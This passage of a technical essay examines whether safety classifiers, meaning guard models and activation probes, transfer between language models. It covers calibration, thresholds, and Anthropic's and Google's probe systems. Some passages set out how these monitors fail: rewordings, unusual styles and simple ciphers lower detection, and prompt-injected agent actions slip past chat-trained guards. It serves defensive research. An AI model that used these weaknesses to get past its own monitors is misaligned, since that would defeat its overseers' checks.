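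Commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than any of the technical conditions. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student has written, and companies that keep their weights private have little reason to give these to a competitor. The same access could help the competitor copy the model's other abilities. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to detect large-scale collection of the model's answers. A competitor that collected some anyway and trained on them would be doing a form of off-policy distillation, which gave no lasting benefit in Shang and colleagues' test.

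A company could instead release a small model made only for teaching safety. Judging by SafeLM, which barely beats guessing on MMLU, this might do little commercial harm because such a model would be too weak to compete with commercial ones. The company would also have to share suitable safety prompts, and it might hesitate if they revealed which dangerous subjects its training covers.

Even then, each receiving developer would have to run the distillation, protect its model's other abilities and test the result. A developer using a published guard model can skip the training, and a business that only rents access to a model would have no use for the teacher model.

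## How a text classifier performs on a model it was not built for

A published guard model is much less useful to a developer if it makes many more mistakes on answers from that developer's model. Researchers usually test guard models with F1, which summarizes a classifier's errors, and expected calibration error, which compares its confidence with its accuracy.

### F1 and calibration error

A classifier can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines them:

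$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of harmful texts the classifier flags, $FP$ is the number of harmless texts it flags, and $FN$ is the number of harmful texts it misses. A perfect classifier scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. On 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, it makes 45 correct flags, 5 false alarms and 5 misses, so F1 is 90/100, or 0.90. On 10 harmful and 90 harmless answers, it makes 9 correct flags, 9 false alarms and 1 miss, so F1 is 18/28, or 0.64. The classifier flags the same share of harmful and harmless answers in both tests, so F1 falls only because harmful answers are rarer in the second.

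Calibration is about confidence. If a classifier is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 90 of them should be right. To measure this, a researcher sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in that set, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 64 right (80%), then gives 20 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 13 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. Calibration error matters to an operator that blocks an answer when the classifier's confidence is high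 and sends it to a reviewer when confidence is moderate.

### Nine guard models and ten sources of answers

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (October 2024). They considered an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% poor, and no guard model averaged below that on either prompts or answers. Several were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reported an ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for its own guard model.

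To see whether the source of the answers mattered, Liu and colleagues took a set of answers to jailbreak attempts and divided it by the model that wrote them. Ten models had enough answers to compare. These are the results for four of the guard models:

| Guard model | Source of its training answers | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Range of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Internal Llama models | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) | 17.1–36.5% |
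| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2% (Llama 2) | 89.3% (Zephyr) | 22.2–40.8% |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 94.5% (Zephyr) | 9.2–37.3% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 100% (Qwen) | 3.0–30.1% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a guard model generalizes less well if its training answers all come from one model. The table fits this explanation, since the two guard models with more varied training data had much higher minimum scores.

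However, eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 on answers from Llama 2, including two Llama Guard versions trained on Llama models' answers. If unfamiliar writing were the main problem, those two should have scored relatively well on Llama 2. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 refused most of the jailbreaks and so gave few harmful answers. In the invented example above, making harmful answers rarer was enough to reduce F1 from 0.90 to 0.64, a drop nearly as large as the gap for Llama Guard 3. The study doesn't give the number of harmful answers from each model, so this explanation remains possible. It also had only 33 to 69 answers per model, so a few verdicts could noticeably change a score.

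In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that largely avoids this problem. They used the same jailbreak method to send the same 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 and Llama 3, and one researcher labeled all 1,040 answers. The models gave similar numbers of harmful answers, 22 from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3. The team then ran eight automatic methods on the answers, including guard models, language models acting as judges and a search for refusal phrases.

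Six of the eight methods put the two models' attack success rates within one percentage point of each other, as the human labels did. The other two were the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation service. The classifier missed 5 of the harmful answers from Llama 2 but 16 of those from Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation service wrongly flagged 11 answers from Llama 2 and 34 from Llama 3. Of those 34, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or other weapons. The service checks an answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

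The HarmBench result partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as harm, since the classifier treated at least one absurd news story as parody. But the moderation service's false alarms are plain errors, and they were three times as common on one model as on the other. A developer that tested the service only on Llama 2 would have had little warning of them.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

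Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested wording more directly. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, below the usual threshold of 0.5. If a developer's model usually refuses in the second way, this guard model would block its refusals. The user would lose little from a blocked refusal, but a provider that restricts accounts after repeated blocks might restrict someone whose requests the model had already refused.

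The researchers then had a language model reword many answers and ran six open guard models on the results. Depending on the guard model, at least one rewording changed the verdict for between 0.06% and 0.8% of answers confidently rated safe, and for between 36% and 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. A guard model could therefore catch a harmful answer from one model and miss a similar answer from another.

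Unusual styles caused more errors. When the team rewrote answers as legalese, Shakespearean English, melodrama or pirate talk, the share of answers confidently rated safe rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 0.77% to 49% for the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian. Two commercial chatbots probably never differ this much in style, so the effect would be smaller when a developer changes models.

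Some of the changed verdicts may also have been correct, because the rewording may have changed the meaning. A small language model wrote the rewordings and also checked that they kept the meaning. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access". The guard model's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but a person might also judge the two sentences differently.

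Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned the guard models to give all versions of an answer similar scores. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts by about 58% and improved calibration by up to 40%. A guard model's publisher could do this once, before release, and every developer who used the model would benefit.

A guard model may also judge an answer too much by the prompt that precedes it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the answers with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blanks an average 63% probability of being safe after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found the same problem in a guard model they had trained on conventional data. When given matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers, the model judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it was mostly judging the prompt. They corrected this with about 106,000 additional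 training answers.

This shortcut can make a guard model look more portable than it is. If it relies mainly on the prompt, its verdicts will hardly change when a developer replaces the model it guards, but it will still flag a safe refusal of a harmful request. A developer can copy an input classifier with less risk, because it is supposed to read only prompts, and a user's opening message is the same whichever model receives it.

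### Reasoning, other languages and tool calls

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning can contain dangerous instructions even if the model then refuses, and it looks quite different from the answers in most guard models' training data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and answers from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 4 and versions of both with their refusals suppressed. These are some of the F1 scores:

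| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

About 45% of both the answers and the reasoning texts were unsafe, so the gap between those two columns can't be due to unsafe text being rarer in one of them. WildGuard did almost as well as the best guard models on prompts but much worse on answers and reasoning texts. It had been one of the more reliable guard models in the 2024 study, so a guard model that does well on older models' answers may not do well on those of newer models.

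Even YuFeng-XGuard, which did best on answers, flagged 14.8% of harmless answers. The test contains many disguised attacks, so this rate would probably be lower on everyday conversations. But a developer would need to check whether a borrowed guard model could come close to the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed for its newer Constitutional Classifiers.

Other tests found that classifiers had trouble judging reasoning. *ReasoningShield* (2025) attributes this to training data made up mostly of questions and answers. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to judge the safety of reasoning scored 0.834 on data like its training data but 0.448 on the competition's test set. The team dropped that approach and got 0.66 by checking separately whether the request was harmful and whether the model had refused.

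Performance in other languages is harder to predict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a high F1 in English can hide much worse results in other languages if the guard model was not trained on them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, though, 17 of the 18 guard models judged answers more accurately in Chinese than in English. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.1% across 17 languages, five points above the best earlier guard model in that comparison. A developer with many users in Poland would do better to test in Polish than to rely on an average across languages.

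Guard models built for chat do worst when supervising agents. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several guard models complete records of agents' actions and asked whether the agents had behaved safely. Average F1 was 19.1% for Qwen3Guard and 15.7% for Llama Guard 3. On two tests of single actions, they scored 77.3% and 82.3% on the one involving openly harmful requests, but 0% and 26.1% on the one built around attempts to hijack agents.

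*ToolSafe* (2026) similarly found that most guard models recognized dangerous actions when the user had asked for something malicious, but did much worse when the instruction came from prompt injection (text planted in a web page or file to hijack an agent). Emailing a spreadsheet, for example, looks harmless on its own, and a guard model can detect the danger only if it identifies that the instruction came from a web page and not from the user. Some guard models also flagged harmless actions just because the record contained a planted instruction.

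StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard model designed for agents, did far better, scoring 83.3% on the complete records. It was trained on pairs of safe and unsafe actions in the same situation. A company that turns its chatbot into an agent may therefore need a different classifier even if it keeps the same model.

### A small shift with a large effect

F1 can hide a practical problem with copying a classifier to another model, because a commercial filter must have a very low rate of false alarms. A small change can cause this problem, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless exchanges and 5 for harmful ones. The developer sets the threshold at 3.09, which flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and 97.2% of harmful ones.

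Another company puts the same classifier in front of its own model, which discusses sensitive subjects more frankly. Harmless exchanges now have a mean score of 0.5, but the scores of harmful exchanges stay the same. At the old threshold, the classifier flags 0.48% of harmless exchanges. To get back to 0.1%, the company must raise the threshold to 3.59, and the classifier then catches only 92.1% of harmful exchanges.

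If the service handles ten million exchanges a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, the daily numbers are roughly these:

| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.09 | 10,000 | 28 |
| New model, copied threshold | 3.09 | 48,000 | 28 |
| New model, adjusted threshold | 3.59 | 10,000 | 79 |

The company has to choose between 38,000 extra false alarms a day and almost three times as many misses. Yet AUROC, a common benchmark measure of the probability that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one, would fall only from 0.9998 to 0.9993.

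If the harmful exchanges' scores also rose by 0.5, the company could restore the classifier's original performance by raising the threshold to 3.59, which would still catch 97.2% of them. But if the two groups' scores moved closer together, no threshold could restore that performance, and the company would have to train the classifier further.

Several measurements suggest that thresholds often need changing. *RAIL Guard* (2026) scored outputs from four commercial models and found that the share below a fixed pass mark ranged from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 17.0% for GPT-5.2. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality, but an operator that blocked everything below the mark would still block about three times as large a share of outputs from GPT-5.2 as from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

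*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a simpler filter, which raises an alert when text is too similar to known examples. Its threshold produced no alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When both models were given the same new tasks, it flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one and 35.9% from the other. The wording of the tasks and the format of their source material had also changed, so the change of model can't be the whole explanation for the increase in false alarms.

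A detector can also raise more false alarms on real users' prompts than on the prompts used to set its threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on clean, prepared prompts, then applied them to prompts from real users. The false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. These detectors read the model's internal activations instead of text, but a text classifier could also exceed its intended false alarm rate if the developer sets its threshold on unrepresentative prompts.

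*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for adjustment. The team gave guard models an unfamiliar task, checking whether cases complied with rules on matters such as data protection and health care. Resetting the normal threshold with ten labeled pairs of cases raised Qwen3Guard's F1 from 0.158 to 0.804 and WildGuard's from 0.124 to 0.715. The models' scores already separated most violations from acceptable cases, and only the threshold was in the wrong place.

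### What the receiving developer must supply

Copying the guard model's weights takes minutes, but the receiving developer has to provide several other things itself:

- Sample traffic, with its own model's answers. A public collection of conversations can supply prompts, but the answers in it come from a different model. Low false alarm rates need large samples. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless exchanges would produce only about ten flags, which is too few to measure the rate precisely.
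- A policy. Guard models and safety datasets often follow conflicting ones, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and giving the guard model a new rule may not be enough. Sadhu and colleagues tested one that could usually cite the relevant clause, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced the clause with one that allowed the behavior. Step-by-step reasoning avoided this problem, which is a good sign for gpt-oss-safeguard.
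- A threshold, along with the instructions that surround each text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point across seven instruction templates for Qwen3Guard, but by 20.7 points for the smallest ShieldGemma. If the developer wants reliable confidence scores as well, it can use temperature scaling, which makes them more or less extreme without changing any verdicts. This works best with labeled examples from the developer's own product.
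- An appeals route. In the invented example, even the original system flags 10,000 harmless exchanges a day. Users need a way to report mistakes, and someone has to review the reports and use them to improve the policy or the threshold.
- Fresh red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the whole system, especially if the new model is more capable than the original one. Encoded text is an obvious thing to test. When Wu and colleagues used prompts disguised with simple ciphers, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on answers fell to 35.2%.

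Moving a classifier to a new model therefore usually means adjusting it rather than copying it. A developer can use a guard model unchanged for rough measurements or as a simple prompt filter, but should at least set its own threshold before letting the guard model block customers' conversations. This is still much less work than training a new classifier, so the need for adjustment weakens the case for portability but doesn't refute it.

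There is less evidence that changing the model alone makes adjustment necessary. Most of the large failures also involved a new policy, a new kind of text or different traffic. A better experiment would send the same prompts to models from several developers, use the same classifier and threshold for all of them, and have people label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would need about 100,000 harmless answers from each model to measure a false alarm rate near 0.1%, and several hundred harmful answers to distinguish a 97% catch rate from 92%. Since the best commercial models refuse most harmful requests, their developers would probably have to supply helpful-only versions.

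The researchers could then reset the threshold for each model and measure the error rates again. If the rates were already similar before the reset, developers could reasonably reuse the classifier unchanged. If they became similar only afterwards, a new threshold would be enough. If large differences remained, the classifier would need further training for each model and would lose much of its advantage over a trained-in fix.

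## Classifiers that read the guarded model's activations

A developer can often put a text classifier in front of another model by setting a new threshold. But running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic and Google have turned to activation probes, which add almost none because they read numbers that the guarded model already computes. Probes lack much of the portability of an external safeguard, because a developer can't simply attach one to a different model.

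### How a probe works

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on the model's activations. After each token of an exchange, it estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ contains one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results and $b$ to get a score, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. In Anthropic's version, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, $\psi_t$ contains activations from every layer of the model.

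Each weight is meaningful only for the model that produced the activations. In the earlier example of a layer with two numbers, text about nerve agents gives (1, 0) in model A and baking recipes give (0, 1), while in model B the two are swapped. A probe for model A might have weights (6, 0) and an offset of −3. It scores the nerve agent text at 3, a 95% probability of harm, and the recipes at −3, a 5% probability. On model B, the same probe would flag the recipes and pass the nerve agent text.

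Real models often differ in size as well. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token and each layer of Qwen2.5-3B produces 2,048, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Using models of the same size doesn't help much. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same width.

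To train its probe, Anthropic uses exchanges that it has labeled as harmful or harmless, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same error measure as in the text classifier's formula, $y$ is the label for the whole exchange, and $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. Averaging stops a single odd token from causing a false alarm. The weights $a_t$ put most of the loss on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly. Without these weights, training would penalize the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful. Only $\bar z_t$ is specific to Claude, because it depends on Claude's activations.

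Probes add little computation because they reuse activations that the guarded model already produces. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic tried its production system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because an alarm only leads to a closer check.

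The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The final flag rate was 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe combined with a small text classifier did better than either one alone or two text classifiers together.

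The combined score also makes the second stage less portable. Suppose a new model raises the probe's scores on harmless exchanges by 2. More of them would then reach the second stage, where each final score would be 1.1 higher even if the text classifier judged the exchange exactly as before. A developer moving the system to a new model would have to treat its parts differently:

| Part of the system | What a new model requires |
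|---|---|
| Written rules, training exchanges and labels | Copy |
| Loss function and averaging method | Copy |
| Text classifier in the second stage | Copy, or adjust after testing |
| Probe weights and offset | Train again |
| Both thresholds and the 0.55/0.45 weighting | Check, and probably set again |

Anthropic hasn't released the classifier, so only Anthropic can copy everything marked "copy". A competitor could reuse the loss function and overall design described in the paper, but would have to supply the rest.

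### What portability costs

Before adding probes, Anthropic built a two-stage system that reads only text. Its first stage was a language model about a third of the size of the second-stage classifier. Comparing this system with the later one gives a rough price for keeping both stages portable:

| System | Classifier compute (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming attempts | Flag rate on real traffic |
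|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, text only | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The text-only system needs about eight times as much computing power as the system with a probe. These figures compare the classifiers with one another, not with Claude, so 3.5 doesn't mean the safeguards add 3.5% to the computing power needed to run the model.

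Most of the compute saving comes from replacing the first stage. In the text-only system, the first classifier processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the compute, while about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If the first stage used no compute, the total would fall from 27.8 to about 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% would then reduce it to about 3.5, the figure Anthropic reports.

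In absolute terms, though, Anthropic made the larger saving before it added the probe, while its classifiers were still portable. Replacing the single exchange classifier with two text-only stages cut compute from 150 to 27.8, partly through newer classifier models and more efficient software. The probe then saved another 24. A company with modest traffic might not find that last saving worth maintaining a different probe for every model.

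It's unclear from the security figures which system is safer. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in the text-only system in 569,000 attempts and one in the probe system in 198,000. At the text-only system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce fewer than two, so the difference could easily be chance. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The text-only system flagged slightly less real traffic. On this evidence, a developer that prefers text-only classifiers mainly needs more computing power, with no clear loss of protection.

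### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published work on probes in the same month. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, notes that the two companies independently arrived at very similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer halfway through the model and, unlike Anthropic's, classify only the user's input. Google drew on the findings when using probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

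The team compared the probes with prompted classifiers, which are ordinary Gemini models instructed to judge whether a prompt is an attack. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

A cascade of the probe and Gemini did better still. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Gemini. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The second stage is a prompted model that reads text, so another developer could reproduce this stage with its own model and a similar prompt.

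Long inputs caused the most trouble. Many probes average their scores over all tokens, and in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens the average can hide a short harmful passage. Google's solution was to average within a window of ten tokens and take the highest result:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

The probe learns to compute $v_j$, the evidence of harm at token $j$, and $\alpha_j$, how much attention to give that token. The actual probe has ten such pairs. The table compares it with simpler designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighted error combines all the team's tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

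| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Google's chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

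Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The chosen probe learned only from short prompts and did nearly as well. This makes the probe easier to move between models, since a developer that has to retrain it for each one would otherwise pay the higher cost each time.

The probe was less reliable on disguised attacks. It missed 42.5% of a set of AI-generated attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, far above the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed for its classifiers on public conversations. Both weaknesses are good reasons to keep a text classifier behind the probe.

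In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on Gemma-2 9B, an open model, using twelve public datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news. The best designs had a median AUROC of about 0.975, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.5 for guessing. The plain attention probe, which had failed on long attacks, was among the best on these datasets. The team trained every probe afresh, so the tests show that the designs work on another model but don't show whether an already trained probe would.

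### The reply that rebuilding is cheap

If a developer can train a new probe quickly, it may not matter that the old one doesn't transfer. The training exchanges and labels are text, so the developer can reuse them and only has to run the exchanges through the new model and record the activations. Google's training set had just 3,175 prompts. Anthropic used about a quarter of the data it had for its text classifiers and found that more data didn't help.

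A portable text classifier can supply the labels for training a probe. Anthropic labeled the exchanges for its experimental probe with a Constitutional Classifier, and Bakker and Louizos used Llama Guard 3 to label answers from several models. A developer could therefore protect a new model with an existing guard model first, then use the guard model's verdicts to train a probe that needs much less compute. The probe would probably learn some of the guard model's mistakes, but the developer wouldn't need people to label thousands of exchanges.

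Anthropic trained one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its experiments, while its production system used a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that a new model needs a new probe, though Cunningham and colleagues don't set out a policy for future releases.

Like a fix trained into the weights, a probe is specific to one model, though the method for building it can be reused on others. But training a probe doesn't change the guarded model's weights, so it can't make the model less capable or change its answers in unexpected ways. A bad probe causes false alarms and misses, and the developer can switch it off. Rebuilding a probe for a new model is therefore a much smaller burden than repeating refusal training or unlearning.

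The developer still has to test the classifier after training it. Anthropic's production system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and training the classifier presumably takes much less work. A developer might reasonably repeat only part of that testing for a minor update, but it would need to know which updates are minor.

### When the same model changes

Several studies have tested whether a probe still works after the model it guards is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on two open models, then changed the models without changing the probes. When the weights were stored at lower precision, a common way to save memory, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information failed most often, and those that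 distinguished requests a model should refuse from similar harmless ones held up best.

Tsatsos (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and used them unchanged on later models further trained from the same bases. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe measures activations only along its own direction, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't affect it.

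The two studies used probes differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Duan read only the last token of each prompt, at six fixed layers. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and chose the layers that worked best. Duan's tasks also included private information, which produced nearly half of the large drops.

A probe's false alarm rate can rise sharply after a model update even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed while updating the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons, which used 16 public updates, and in the worst case rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer that checked only AUROC would have missed the increase.

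In one comparison, the opposite happened when Mistral updated its 7-billion-parameter chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their previous rate, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. This failure is more dangerous because users don't complain when false alarms drop, so the missed prompts can go unnoticed.

The repair is simple if the developer has kept a set of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 such prompts through the updated model and chose the threshold that again flagged 1% of them. In all nine comparisons in the first part of their study, this brought the false alarm rate back to within 4% of its target, with no new labels. Text classifiers often need the same adjustment, but a classifier that reads activations can need it after an update to the guarded model, even if users' prompts haven't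 changed.

Duan proposed a more elaborate repair, which runs unlabeled text through the old and new models and learns a formula for converting the new activations into the old format. It worked in all 111 cases he tested, but the standard was fairly easy to meet, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tested the same idea, one version of the conversion left the false alarm rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13. For most updates, resetting the threshold looks like the better first step.

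Resetting the threshold can't help if the new model has a different width, because the old probe then has the wrong number of weights. Shire and Kim excluded the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the widths differ, although both models come from Google. Some learned conversions work between models of different widths, but the developer has to fit one for each new model. A company that follows one developer's releases can therefore expect some of its probes to last through several updates before they need to be converted or replaced.

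### Moving a probe between unrelated models

Researchers have also tried to make probes that read a common format. Bakker and Louizos describe each text by how it relates to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers of model $m$ into one long vector $g^{(m)}(x)$ for a text $x$, and do the same for each anchor $a_i$. The probe then reads only the angles between them:

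$$R^{(m)}(x) = \big[s_1,\dots,s_k\big], \qquad s_i = \arccos\frac{g^{(m)}(x)\cdot g^{(m)}(a_i)}{\|g^{(m)}(x)\|\,\|g^{(m)}(a_i)\|}$$

With $k$ anchors, each text has $k$ angles in every model, whatever the model's size. In the two-number example, suppose one anchor is about nerve agents and another is about baking. A new text about nerve agents would be at 0 degrees to the first anchor and 90 degrees to the second in both models, even though its activations are (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. A probe trained on the angles could therefore work on both models.

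The method works better for some tasks than others. On multiple-choice questions, probes often did almost as well on a new model as on the original. Bakker and Louizos tested safety monitoring with 600 anchors and two sets of prompts. Moving the probe between models in a group of six lowered AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864 on one set and from 0.875 to 0.836 on the other.

Results were less predictable for models from outside the group. On the second set, AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. AUROC was even lower for all three on the first set, but those figures are uncertain because the newer models produced few unsafe answers. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos fixed the false alarm rate at 10%, which is about a hundred times the rate that would be acceptable in a commercial filter. Their method may be useful for rough monitoring, but it isn't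 yet a substitute for training a new probe.

Other methods train a converter for each model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) connects models to a shared activation format and trains probes on four of them. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 on those four and 0.959 on OLMo, which was added later without changing the probes or their thresholds. The probes sorted text into nine general categories, so the result doesn't establish that a safety filter would transfer as well. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on code and language identification. Retraining the probes restored their performance.

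These methods reduce the need for labeled data, but someone must still run text through the new model and record its activations. Anyone who can do that can usually train an ordinary probe too, especially with a guard model to supply the labels. Transferring a probe would help most when the original training data is secret or too sensitive to share, because a company could pass on the finished probe and a set of harmless anchors instead of the data.

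### Who can't use a probe

A business that rents access to a model normally sends and receives only text. Without the activations, it can't train a probe, run one or check whether an old threshold still works. It has to rely on whatever probes the model's provider runs, which enforce the provider's policy. If a tutoring company also wants to keep its chatbot from discussing gambling, it needs a text classifier or the provider's help.

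The same limit applies to an independent company that sells safety filters, unless its customers run open-weight models on their own machines. It also applies to outside auditors who have no access to a model's internals. Duan says text guardrails are easier to reuse across models than activation monitors, which are tied to one particular model version.

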